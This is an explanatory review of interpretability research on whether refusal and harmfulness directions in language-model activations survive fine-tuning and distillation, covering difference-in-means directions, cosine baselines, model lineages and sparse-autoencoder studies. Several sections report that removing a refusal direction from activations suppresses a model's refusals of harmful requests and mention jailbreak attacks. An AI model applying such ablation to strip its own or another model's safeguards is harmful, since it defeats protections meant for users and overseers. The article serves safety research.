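# Do refusal and harmfulness directions persist when a language model is fine-tuned or distilled?

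## Concept directions and models that share a base

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow or refuse instructions. They then post-train the base model with some mixture of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The result is usually an instruct model, which does what users ask and refuses many harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can train the instruct model further, or train the base model differently, for instance on reasoning written by a larger model (chain-of-thought distillation).

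Any of these steps can change how a model responds to a harmful request, but researchers can't tell from the responses alone what changed inside the model. They therefore study activations, the numbers a network computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. In each of several models derived from the same base, they find a direction in activation space associated with refusal, or with the harmfulness of the request, and they measure the angles between the different models' directions. People often take a small angle as proof that a safety-relevant representation survived training, and a large one as proof that training destroyed or replaced it. Whether either conclusion is justified depends on what a direction is, what makes two directions comparable, and what "survived" means.

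### The residual stream

Language models of this kind are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same structure. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of d numbers. Every layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Course notes from Bau Lab credit the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 Anthropic article.

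Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Here x is the vector at one token position. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two models tested in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026).

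Layers only add to the residual stream, so what an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. Many researchers use the working hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in this space, and that an activation lies further along the direction when more of the concept is present. The methods below depend on this hypothesis.

### Computing a direction

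The usual recipe is to take the difference in means. Researchers run a model on n harmful prompts and m harmless ones, record the residual-stream vector at the same layer and token position each time, average each group, and subtract:

r = (1/n) Σ x(harmful prompt) − (1/m) Σ x(harmless prompt)

Suppose the residual stream had three dimensions instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts give the activations (3, 1, 4) and (5, 3, 2), with mean (4, 2, 3). Two harmless prompts give (1, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 2), with mean (2, 1, 1). The difference between the means is r = (2, 1, 2). Dividing r by its length, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, gives the unit vector (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), which has length 1 and the same direction as r.

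The dot product of each activation with that unit vector measures how far along the direction the activation lies. The harmful prompts have dot products of 5 and 5.67, and the harmless ones 1 and 3.67. The group averages are 5.33 and 2.33, and the distance between them, called the projection gap, is exactly 3. Along a model's own difference-in-means direction, this gap always equals the length of r. As Arditi and colleagues point out, r therefore shows both which way the groups differ and by how much.

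Topic, length and phrasing vary within both groups of prompts, so averaging largely cancels out their effects and leaves whatever differs systematically between the groups. The researcher hopes that this is harm or refusal, but the resulting direction will include any other consistent difference between the two sets of prompts.

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful prompts from four collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and 128 harmless prompts from the instruction dataset Alpaca. They recorded activations at the chat template tokens between the user's instruction and the model's answer. This gave one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position, and they chose one by its effect on refusals over another 32 prompts of each kind. This selection method suits the study of one model but can cause problems when comparing related models, because the best layer may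 differ between them and vectors from different layers are not directly comparable.

The choice of which prompts to contrast matters as much. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones, which is reasonable for an instruct model that refuses nearly all of the harmful set. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) instead contrasted prompts the model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered. They also averaged activations over several tokens, either at the end of the prompt or across the whole chain of thought. Both methods produce what is called a "refusal direction", but the two directions may differ when a model answers harmful prompts or refuses harmless ones.

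### Cosine similarity and its chance level

To compare two directions, researchers compute their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. Suppose a fine-tuned relative of the toy model has the difference vector (2, 2, 1) on the same prompts. This vector also has length 3, and its dot product with (2, 1, 2) is 8, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89.

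Cosines are easy to overrate because the share of one unit vector's squared length that lies along another is the square of their cosine. That share is 79% for a cosine of 0.89 but only 25% for a cosine of 0.5, with the other 75% in directions perpendicular to the second vector. A share of one half requires a cosine of about 0.71.

Cosine similarities are also easy to underrate, because almost any two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random unit vector is the random vector's component along that direction. The squares of the vector's d components add up to 1, and by symmetry each square has an expected value of 1/d. The cosine therefore averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096 and 0.017 for d = 3,584.

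A cosine of 0.1 in the larger space is thus more than six standard deviations from chance, but projecting one direction onto the other captures only 1% of its squared length. Two directions can therefore be far more similar than chance would predict and still be mostly different.

The chance figure of 0.016 also assumes that directions spread evenly over the space, and real activations do not. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated why some coordinates stand out in trained transformers when theory gives them no special role. It tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update for each coordinate separately. If the same few coordinates dominate the activations of two related models, two difference vectors can both have large components there, whatever the prompts were about. This can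 raise their cosine well above 0.016, which makes that figure a very lenient baseline.

### Why the models need a common ancestor

A cosine multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so it makes sense only if their entries correspond. A transformer's design doesn't fix what each entry stands for. Once the scaling factors in a trained model's normalisation steps have been folded into the neighbouring matrices, we can apply the same rotation to every residual-stream vector and adjust every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. This changes every activation vector but leaves the outputs exactly the same. Which of these equivalent arrangements a model ends up with depends on its random starting weights and the course of its training.

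Two separately pretrained models therefore have no common axes. Even if they represent a concept in the same way, the cosine between their directions for it could be indistinguishable from zero. If the models have different widths, as Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B do, the cosine is undefined.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) measured the effect in nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained from a different random start. McCann used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild activations from a dictionary of features. An autoencoder trained on one copy rebuilt another copy's activations less accurately than always predicting the average would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies on one batch of activations, the explained variance came within 0.025 of what the autoencoder achieved on its original copy. The fitted rotations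 looked like random ones in McCann's tests.

McCann is a single independent researcher who worked on very small models and left models above 10 billion parameters as an open test. Matched dictionary features in different copies also have an average cosine above 0.9, which is hard to reconcile with the other results because a random rotation of 512 axes should make it almost impossible. The strong claim that the rotation is fully random therefore deserves some caution. The weaker claim that separate pretraining runs share no axes follows from the symmetry argument and does not depend on the rotation being fully random.

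Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts with the axes already set. The updates adjust existing weights, later layers already read from particular directions, and the training objective doesn't reward rotating everything at once. Coordinate 17 in the child should therefore mean roughly what it meant in the parent, and two children of one parent should share axes for the same reason.

That argument supports only an expectation of approximate agreement. McCann reports that the rotation account also holds between checkpoints of a single training run, so common descent alone does not keep the axes fixed, at least during pretraining. A comparison therefore needs a control, another concept whose direction should stay the same. Truthfulness can serve as one. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used true and false statements to compute a truthfulness direction in Llama-3.1-8B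 and in two models fine-tuned from it, and found that the three directions were closely aligned.

They also used the base model's direction as a classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across six datasets, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points below to 3.8 points above that of the instruct model's own direction. A large rotation of the axes would have prevented both results. For this family at least, a general change of coordinates is therefore unlikely to explain any difference between two refusal directions.

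### The family trees

Studies of whether these directions persist compare models that are related in different ways, and the type of relationship determines what can be inferred from similar directions. The trees below show which model each model's weights came from. They don't show teachers as ancestors, because a student is trained on its teacher's text or output probabilities and doesn't inherit its weights.

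```
Llama-3.1-8B (base)
├── Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
├── Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT
└── DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B

Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base)
└── DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct
└── DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct
└── the same model after logit distillation
```

The simplest comparison is between a base model and its own instruct model. Du and colleagues make this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and their refusal experiments also include a small Qwen model and Gemma-2-9B. They add models that have had only supervised fine-tuning, such as Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, and describe them as intermediate. The Tulu model is intermediate in its amount of training, but it is not a stage in the training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models were trained from the same base, the Tulu model on a separate dataset.

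Chain-of-thought distillation also mostly offers sibling comparisons. The Chinese company DeepSeek released six small models that it had fine-tuned on samples from its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that the two smaller ones in the trees above started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B and were trained on about 800,000 samples. DeepSeek's model card lists the parents of all six. The Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters come from the Qwen2.5-Math models of the same size, those with 14 and 32 billion from the general Qwen2.5 base models, and the 8-billion Llama from Llama-3.1-8B. Only the largest, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, starts from an instruct model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

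The appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on these models, has the same list.

Other sources name the wrong base models. NVIDIA's page for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lists its base as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication work, lists the base of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as "Qwen2.5-Math-14B".

Mistaking a sibling model for a parent can reverse a conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B were trained separately from the same base. A high cosine between their refusal directions would therefore not show that distillation preserved the instruct model's direction, because the distilled model never started with it. Both models may have kept a direction that was already in the base, or each round of training may have built a similar one. The second explanation is plausible because the distilled model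 was trained on samples from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 went through reinforcement learning with a safety reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, and that no safety-specific training is on record for the distilled models. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher also needs the base model's direction.

A low cosine between siblings also cannot show that distillation erased the instruct model's refusal direction, because the distilled model never had that direction in its weights. Distillation could have erased a refusal direction in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which started with an instruct model's refusals, so a difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion results cannot be attributed to size alone.

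A suitable comparison for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is an instruct model also trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a different immediate parent, so comparing with it mixes the effect of distillation with that of specialised mathematics training.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) train instruct models further and compare them with their starting checkpoints. The students are Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and each learns from a larger instruct model in its own family. The method is logit distillation, with half of the training loss coming from reference answers and half from matching the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Budathoki and colleagues call the student before distillation the "base" model, but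 it has already had safety training, so a change in its refusal direction is a change in something the model had before.

The distance between models that share a base varies widely across these studies. DeepSeek trained its distilled models for two to three passes over the 800,000 samples in batches of 64, or roughly 25,000 to 37,500 updates. Budathoki and colleagues used an instruction dataset of about 15,000 examples and limited the change in each weight matrix to a low-rank correction (a method called LoRA, here with rank 8). Assuming shared axes is much safer in their case, so a high cosine is less surprising.

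### Three things that "persists" can mean

Even when two models are suitably related, the claim that a representation persists is ambiguous. It can mean that the new model's direction points the same way as the old one, that harmful and harmless prompts still fall at different positions along the direction, or that the direction still affects whether the model refuses. Cosine similarity measures only the first of these.

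In the toy model, r = (2, 1, 2) and the projection gap is 3. If further training shrinks the difference vector to (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), the cosine between the old and new vectors is exactly 1, but the gap falls to 0.3. If each group's projections are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold halfway between the means sorts about 93% of prompts correctly before the further training and about 56% after it, which is little better than chance.

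The cosine can also fall while the gap stays the same. When the old direction is applied to the new model, the gap along it equals the length of the new difference vector times the cosine between the old and new directions. A descendant with a cosine of only 0.5 but a difference vector twice as long therefore has the same gap along the old direction as its parent had. Someone who looked only at the cosine would report that three quarters of the direction had disappeared, even though the old direction would still separate harmful from harmless prompts as well as before, provided the scatter had not grown. For this reason, Budathoki and colleagues separately measure the cosine between the student's refusal directions before and after distillation and the projection gap between harmful and harmless prompts.

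Testing whether a model uses a direction requires a different type of experiment, because a model can carry information that doesn't affect its behaviour. A base model may well have activations that distinguish a question about explosives from one about baking, yet continue both texts in the same helpful tone. Researchers therefore intervene on the activations. They add the direction while the model processes a harmless request and check whether it refuses, or they remove the component along the direction and check whether the model refuses harmful requests less often. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 chat models and concluded from the results that a single direction mediates refusal.

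Du and colleagues report all three kinds of evidence that the truthfulness direction persists from the base model to the instruct model. The two models' directions align, and the base model's direction classifies statements inside the instruct model. Adding the base model's direction to the instruct model's activations also shifts its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as strongly as adding the instruct model's own direction does. The two directions' scores for intervention strength range from 0.62 to 0.90 across these tests and never differ from each other by more than 0.04.

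## The case that fine-tuned models inherit the base model's representation

A base model may already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before anyone trains it to refuse. Its training text includes a lot about crime, weapons and abuse, and recognising such material helps it predict what comes next. On this view, safety training only has to connect an existing representation to refusal, which is a much smaller change than learning the representation from scratch. A direction similar to the instruct model's refusal direction should then be recognisable in its base model.

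The idea goes back to Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction mediating refusal in 13 models. All 13 were instruct models, so the finding did not show where the direction came from. They took up that question in Appendix J of the same paper.

### The instruct model's direction in base activations

In Appendix J, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and harmless prompts through four instruct models and their base models, and recorded the activations at the last token position. Base models have no chat template, so the researchers ended each base-model prompt with a newline and used the activation there. They then computed the cosine between each activation and the refusal direction they had extracted from the corresponding instruct model.

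Cosines in the base models were much like those in the instruct models, high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that safety training probably repurposes a representation the base model already has rather than creating the direction from scratch.

This experiment tests whether the base model's activations separate along the instruct model's refusal direction. Each cosine in Appendix J is between one activation and that direction. Arditi and colleagues never computed a refusal direction from the base model's own activations, so the experiment does not compare two directions.

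The distinction has large numerical consequences, because the projection gap along a borrowed direction depends on the length of the difference vector as well as on the cosine. Suppose the base model's own difference-in-means vector has length 20 and a cosine of only 0.15 with the instruct model's direction. The gap is then 3, which sorts about 93% of prompts correctly if the scatter is the same as in the toy model. Yet the instruct model's direction captures only about 2% of the base vector's squared length. Two clearly separated groups are therefore compatible with two nearly perpendicular directions. (Arditi and colleagues used cosines, which also divide by the length of each activation, but the same reasoning applies.)

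Appendix J is still evidence against the opposite extreme, in which safety training places refusal in a part of the space unrelated to harm. If that had happened, base activations should have separated very little along the refusal direction. With a cosine at the chance level of about 0.016, the gap in this example would be only about 0.3.

### Recognising harm before safety training

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) state this view most clearly in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. They argue that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, and that safety training associates those concepts with refusal. They studied models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At every layer, they trained two simple classifiers to distinguish malicious questions from normal ones using the last token's activation. One classifier was linear, and the other was a network with a single layer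 of 100 neurons. The malicious questions came from three published collections, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones.

After the first few layers, both classifiers distinguished malicious questions from normal ones with more than 95% accuracy, and they did about as well on base models as on instruct models. To look for the connection to refusal, Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to intermediate activations to show which tokens each layer would favour if it were the last. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, these tokens had a positive tone for normal questions and a negative tone for malicious ones. In the base model, Llama-2-7B, both kinds of question gave neutral tokens such as "answer".

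They also measured how consistently the middle layers produced the same few tokens across malicious questions. Across seven instruct models, higher consistency went with fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of −0.52 for plain malicious questions and −0.81 for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Seven models is a small sample for a correlation, but one would expect this pattern if safety training added a link between recognising harm and refusing.

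The classifiers' accuracy may not come from detecting harmfulness. People and language models write differently, so a classifier could have learned to recognise questions written by GPT-4 and Claude. The test on the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, doesn't rule this out. The classifiers did no better than guessing there, which Zhou and colleagues take as proof that they were not overfitting. However, the embedding of the last token contains nothing about the rest of the question, so accuracy would be near chance whether the later layers represented harmfulness or only writing style.

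Evidence on broader moral concepts also supports inheritance. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares seven base models, from Mistral-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, with their instruct versions. All the base models had directions that separated text about each of five moral foundations, which are categories of moral concern from psychology. Post-training strengthened some of these separations and weakened others, but did not introduce them. The criteria for counting a separation included an AUC above 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, so some of the separations in the base models may be weak.

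Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared a moral representation across 25 stages of training in OLMo-3-7B, which has many released intermediate checkpoints. The representation was a three-dimensional subspace spanned by the differences in means between moral and neutral text from three datasets. Its cosine with the finished base model's subspace was already 0.869 after 1,000 steps of pretraining and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the cosine to 0.757, an angle of about 40 degrees, and it stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 through all later preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

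This example shows that an inherited representation can form early, persist through every stage of post-training, and still rotate by 40 degrees. The early value of 0.869 is hard to reconcile with McCann's report that a model's axes rotate between checkpoints of one training run. However, moral content is different from the harmfulness of a request, and a model could inherit a representation of one without the other.

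### Base models that already refuse

The studies so far show that base models carry information about harm, but not that they act on it. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, refused some harmful requests, though most researchers had assumed that base models didn't refuse at all. They gave the models 100 harmful instructions from the benchmark JailbreakBench and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average the base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the instruct models trained from them. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

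A base model continues whatever text it receives, so the format of the prompt matters. Qwen's base model worked with the unchanged chat template of its instruct version, while Gemma's needed a slightly modified template. For LLaMA 1, Kissane and colleagues used plain labels for the user and the assistant. They left out the opening description of a helpful assistant used with Vicuna, the instruct model trained from LLaMA 1, because it might have led the base model to refuse.

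Kissane and colleagues then used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute one refusal direction in each base model and another in its instruct model, and tested both in the base model. Adding either direction made the Qwen and Gemma base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but they also refused harmless ones. Removing the refusal direction from their activations almost eliminated the refusals they gave without intervention. The researchers concluded that in these two families, fine-tuning strengthens a refusal mechanism that pretraining has already built.

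The removal test is more informative than the addition test, because adding a large enough vector could make a model refuse even if the model never uses that direction itself. Removing a direction can reduce refusals only if the model's own refusals depend on it or if the removal damages the model more generally. When removing the instruct model's direction makes the base model refuse less, this suggests that the base model's refusals already depended on part of what that direction captures. The test doesn't measure the angle between the two models' directions, since two vectors can have the same effect on refusals while sharing only the component that refusals depend on.

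LLaMA 1 gave a different result. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt sentences, where Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Adding directions still induced refusals, but LLaMA 1's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims not to understand the request or to be unable to carry it out. Removing a direction did not suppress refusals in LLaMA 1. In Vicuna, removing Vicuna's own direction suppressed them, but removing LLaMA 1's did not. Kissane and colleagues think fine-tuning may have added new representations of refusal in this family.

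The exception matters because LLaMA 1 was the only one of the three whose pretraining data certainly predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Web text from after that date contains many ChatGPT transcripts, including refusals. Readers of the post also pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction examples and synthetic text from Qwen 1.5 models. If Qwen 1.5 was pretrained on similar data, its "base" model had in effect already received some post-training. The clearest evidence that instruct models inherit a refusal mechanism therefore comes from the two base models most likely to have been trained on examples of assistants refusing.

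Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 did refuse. Kissane also tested Pythia 12B, whose pretraining collection, the Pile, is public, and reported in the comments that it refused 13% of harmful requests. When Vicuna's description of a helpful assistant was placed before each request, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. A model apparently learns from ordinary text that an assistant would turn down such requests, but in LLaMA 1 that knowledge apparently doesn't lie along the direction an instruct model later uses.

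### Sparse autoencoders and shared features

If fine-tuning reuses the base model's representations, the two models' activations should be made of the same parts. Sparse autoencoders, the networks McCann used to compare separately trained copies of Pythia, offer a way to check. An autoencoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In the version called TopK, with bias vectors a and c,

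z = TopK(W_enc(x − a) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + a

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, called a feature, and x̂ is a weighted sum of the few active features. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Researchers hope each feature then stands for a recognisable concept, such as Python code or legal language.

Researchers test transfer by training the autoencoder on a base model's activations and applying it to the instruct model's. They can measure how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, and how much worse the instruct model predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace its own.

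In early tests on Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, autoencoders transferred well between the base and instruct models. The instruct model predicted text almost as well with the base model's autoencoder as with one trained on its own activations. These comparisons excluded activations with unusually large norms, which the autoencoders reconstructed very badly in the opposite model. They made up less than 1% of activations and occurred mostly at the beginning-of-sequence token and at newlines, but their errors spread to later tokens. Transfer failed completely on Gemma v1 2B, whose base and instruct weights differ far more than usual. Fine-tuned models therefore often share features with their base models, but this depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the weights.

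Later Gemma models gave better results. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large public collection of autoencoders, reports that those trained on the Gemma 2 9B base model raised the instruct model's prediction loss only slightly more than those trained on the instruct model itself. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested an autoencoder trained on the smaller Gemma 2 2B base model. Replacing activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the instruct model. The autoencoder therefore describes the two models about equally well, but it loses a good deal of both. An increase of 0.86 multiplies perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by about 2.4.

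### Feature drift

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that an autoencoder can transfer between a base model and its fine-tuned version because the features stay relevant, while fine-tuning changes when and how strongly each one is active. They propose this instead of the simpler explanation that fine-tuning barely changes the activations.

Galichin and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 65,536 features, 100 of them active at a time, on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They measured the fraction of variance the autoencoders left unexplained. Moving from web text to chat conversations raised it by about 5%, and moving from the base to the instruct model raised it by only another 2–3%, so most of the loss in transfer came from the change of text and not from fine-tuning. The autoencoders trained on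 base models did about 9% worse than those trained on the instruct models. The Qwen models lost very little from either change, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. That data also complicates the results on refusal in base models.

They then checked whether the two models' activations were simply alike. On identical text, between 13% and 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, had a cosine below 0.9 between the base and instruct activations. For these tokens they computed two ratios:

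explained ratio = error in rebuilding the instruct activation / squared distance between the base and instruct activations

intersection ratio = features active in both models / features active in either

The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and layers, so the base model's autoencoder produced outputs closer to the instruct activation than the base activation was. It must therefore have captured some of what fine-tuning changed. The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each model had 100 active features, so the two shared about 18 to 67 of them.

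Galichin and colleagues selected these tokens for having different activations, which makes the low overlap less surprising. The TopK rule also replaces a feature completely when it falls from 100th place to 101st, even if its value barely changes. The explained ratio is better evidence than overlap that old features can describe new activations.

In their case study on refusal, they used the method of Arditi and colleagues to compute a refusal direction at layer 15 of the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B. They then selected the autoencoder features whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, once using the instruct model's activations and once using the base model's. For each set, they found the weighted sum of features, with non-negative weights, that best matched the refusal direction.

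| | 64 features selected in the instruct model | 64 features selected in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of its squared length captured | 26% | 12% |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts after removing the rebuilt direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

The direction rebuilt from autoencoder features selected using the instruct model captured only a quarter of the original refusal direction's squared length, but it worked about as well in the removal test. Because the autoencoder had not been trained on the instruct model's activations, Galichin and colleagues infer that safety training built refusal from features the base model already had.

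However, only 5 of the 64 features appeared in both selections. The base model has vectors that can be used to build a working refusal direction, but harmful prompts mostly activate other features in it. Arditi and colleagues proposed a different kind of inheritance, in which the base model already represents harmful prompts along the direction and safety training links it to refusal. In Galichin and colleagues' account, safety training also changes which features harmful prompts activate.

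These features may also depend partly on the autoencoder rather than only on the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two autoencoders trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, differing only in their random starting weights, shared only 30% of their features. The TopK design that Galichin and colleagues used was among the more sensitive to the starting weights. A feature found by one autoencoder may therefore reflect just one of many possible ways to divide up the activations, which is a reason not to take "existing features" too literally.

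### What inheritance predicts for the cosine

If safety training repurposes the base model's direction, the base and instruct models should have similar difference-in-means directions. The cosine between them might be only 0.7 or 0.8, since the moral subspace in OLMo-3 fell to 0.757 and most people would still call it inherited. The refusal direction should be about as stable as the directions for other concepts that post-training leaves in place, such as truthfulness. Its length could change a lot, because making the model respond more strongly to harm would lengthen the difference vector without changing its direction.

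The same account implies how similar sibling models should be. Suppose two models are trained separately from one base, and their refusal directions have cosines c₁ and c₂ with the base direction. If the components added by the two training runs are unrelated, the cosine between the siblings' directions should be about c₁ × c₂, or 0.64 if both are 0.8. A much higher value would mean that both runs had added something similar, which inheritance from the base would not explain.

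If the instruct model inherits only the features, as Galichin and colleagues propose, the cosine similarity between the base and instruct models' directions could be almost anything, because features from the same dictionary can combine into two nearly perpendicular directions. Their results suggest a modest value. The features most sensitive to harm in the base model reconstructed the refusal direction much worse than those selected in the instruct model. If the two models' directions were close, both sets of features should have done about equally well.

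The main weakness of this case is that most of its evidence is about activations or whole sets of features, not the refusal direction. Classifiers show only that the information is present somewhere. An autoencoder's average error depends mostly on directions along which activations vary a lot, and refusal may not be one of them. In the instruct version of OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found the refusal direction in the lowest tenth of directions ranked by variance. An autoencoder could miss such a direction entirely and still appear to transfer well.

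Sparse autoencoders can represent refusal poorly even without being transferred between models. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes autoencoders trained on web text using activations from Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one of the models on which transfer had looked good. These autoencoders could not reconstruct the model's refusal direction from a small number of features, and the feature most related to refusal controlled the model's behaviour less well than the direction did. Good overall reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder captures refusal.

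Comparing the two refusal directions directly avoids this problem. Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of only 0.155 between them in OLMo-3. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) likewise reports that the difference-in-means vector from an OLMo base model had almost no effect on refusals, while the vector from the supervised fine-tuning stage did affect them.

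## The case that post-training creates a different refusal direction

The cosine in OLMo-3 was 0.155, and Du and colleagues also found very little similarity between the refusal direction in the base Llama-3.1-8B and those in its instruct version and the supervised-only Tulu model. The truthfulness directions of these three Llama-based models stayed closely aligned, so a general change of coordinates does not explain the difference.

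### Truthfulness and refusal in the same three models

For truthfulness, Du and colleagues took the difference between the mean activations on true and false statements about cities, inventors, chemical elements and similar subjects. They read the activations at layer 12 and the last input token in all three models.

They chose the layer by causal tracing. They ran a model on a false statement, replaced the activation at one layer and token with the activation from a matching true statement, and recorded how far the output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Repeating this at every layer and token gives a map of where the model stores information about the statement. The base model's maps correlated with those of both descendants at about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so the correlations mainly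 show that the same few positions (the subject, the object and the last token) stand out in every model.

The truthfulness directions themselves had high cosines on both datasets for which the paper shows them. To check this on more data, the researchers used each direction as a probe, a simple classifier that computes

p(true) = σ(h · t)

where h is the activation, t the truthfulness direction and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. They estimated t on five datasets and tested it on a sixth. Counting Mistral-7B-v0.3 and its instruct version as well as the Llama models, there are 18 cases in which a base model's probe competes with a descendant's own probe on the descendant's activations. The base model's probe lost at most 2.3 percentage points, and in 12 of the 18 cases it was the more accurate of the two. A Mistral model with only supervised fine-tuning drops out of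 this comparison because it did no better than guessing on these datasets.

To find the refusal direction, Du and colleagues used 128 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, then chose among candidate directions using Arditi and colleagues' method. In all three Llama models, the best candidate came from layer 11. The base model's direction had "very low cosine similarity" with the other two models' directions, and it generally worked poorly for steering the instruct model. They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction.

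All three models received the same requests from AdvBench and Alpaca, which differ in topic and wording as well as in harmfulness. Those shared differences should have raised the cosines, but the cosines were still very low.

The cosine evidence comes only from the Llama family. The refusal experiments on Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B use only interventions, and the paper has no refusal experiments on its Mistral models.

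### Whether the contrast is fair

The comparison of truthfulness directions held more things constant than the comparison of refusal directions did.

| | Truthfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Text given to the three Llama models | The same statements | The same requests, in different templates |
| Layer | 12 in all three | 11 in all three |
| Token position | Last in all three | Fourth from last in the base, second from last in the Tulu model, last in the instruct model |
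| Basis for choosing the layer or position | Causal tracing | Effect on refusals |
| Similarity of base and post-trained directions | High | Very low |

Du and colleagues put each request in the official chat template for the two post-trained models. For the base model, they put it between the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:" because that format gave the best output. They looked for the direction at the final tokens of the prompt, which therefore differed from model to model.

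The difference in token position adds to this problem. The base model's direction comes from the fourth token from the end of its prompt, which is the last token of the request if the newline, the word "Assistant" and the colon are one token each. The instruct model's direction comes from the end of its chat template, several tokens after the request ends. A model may well represent a harmful request differently at these two positions, so even two directions from the same model could have a low cosine. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, which is the cosine between the instruct model's own directions at the two positions.

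Qwen and Gemma would have been better candidates because, in each family, the best direction came from the same layer and position in the base and instruct models, and the base model's template was nearly identical to the instruct model's. But these are the two families without reported cosines.

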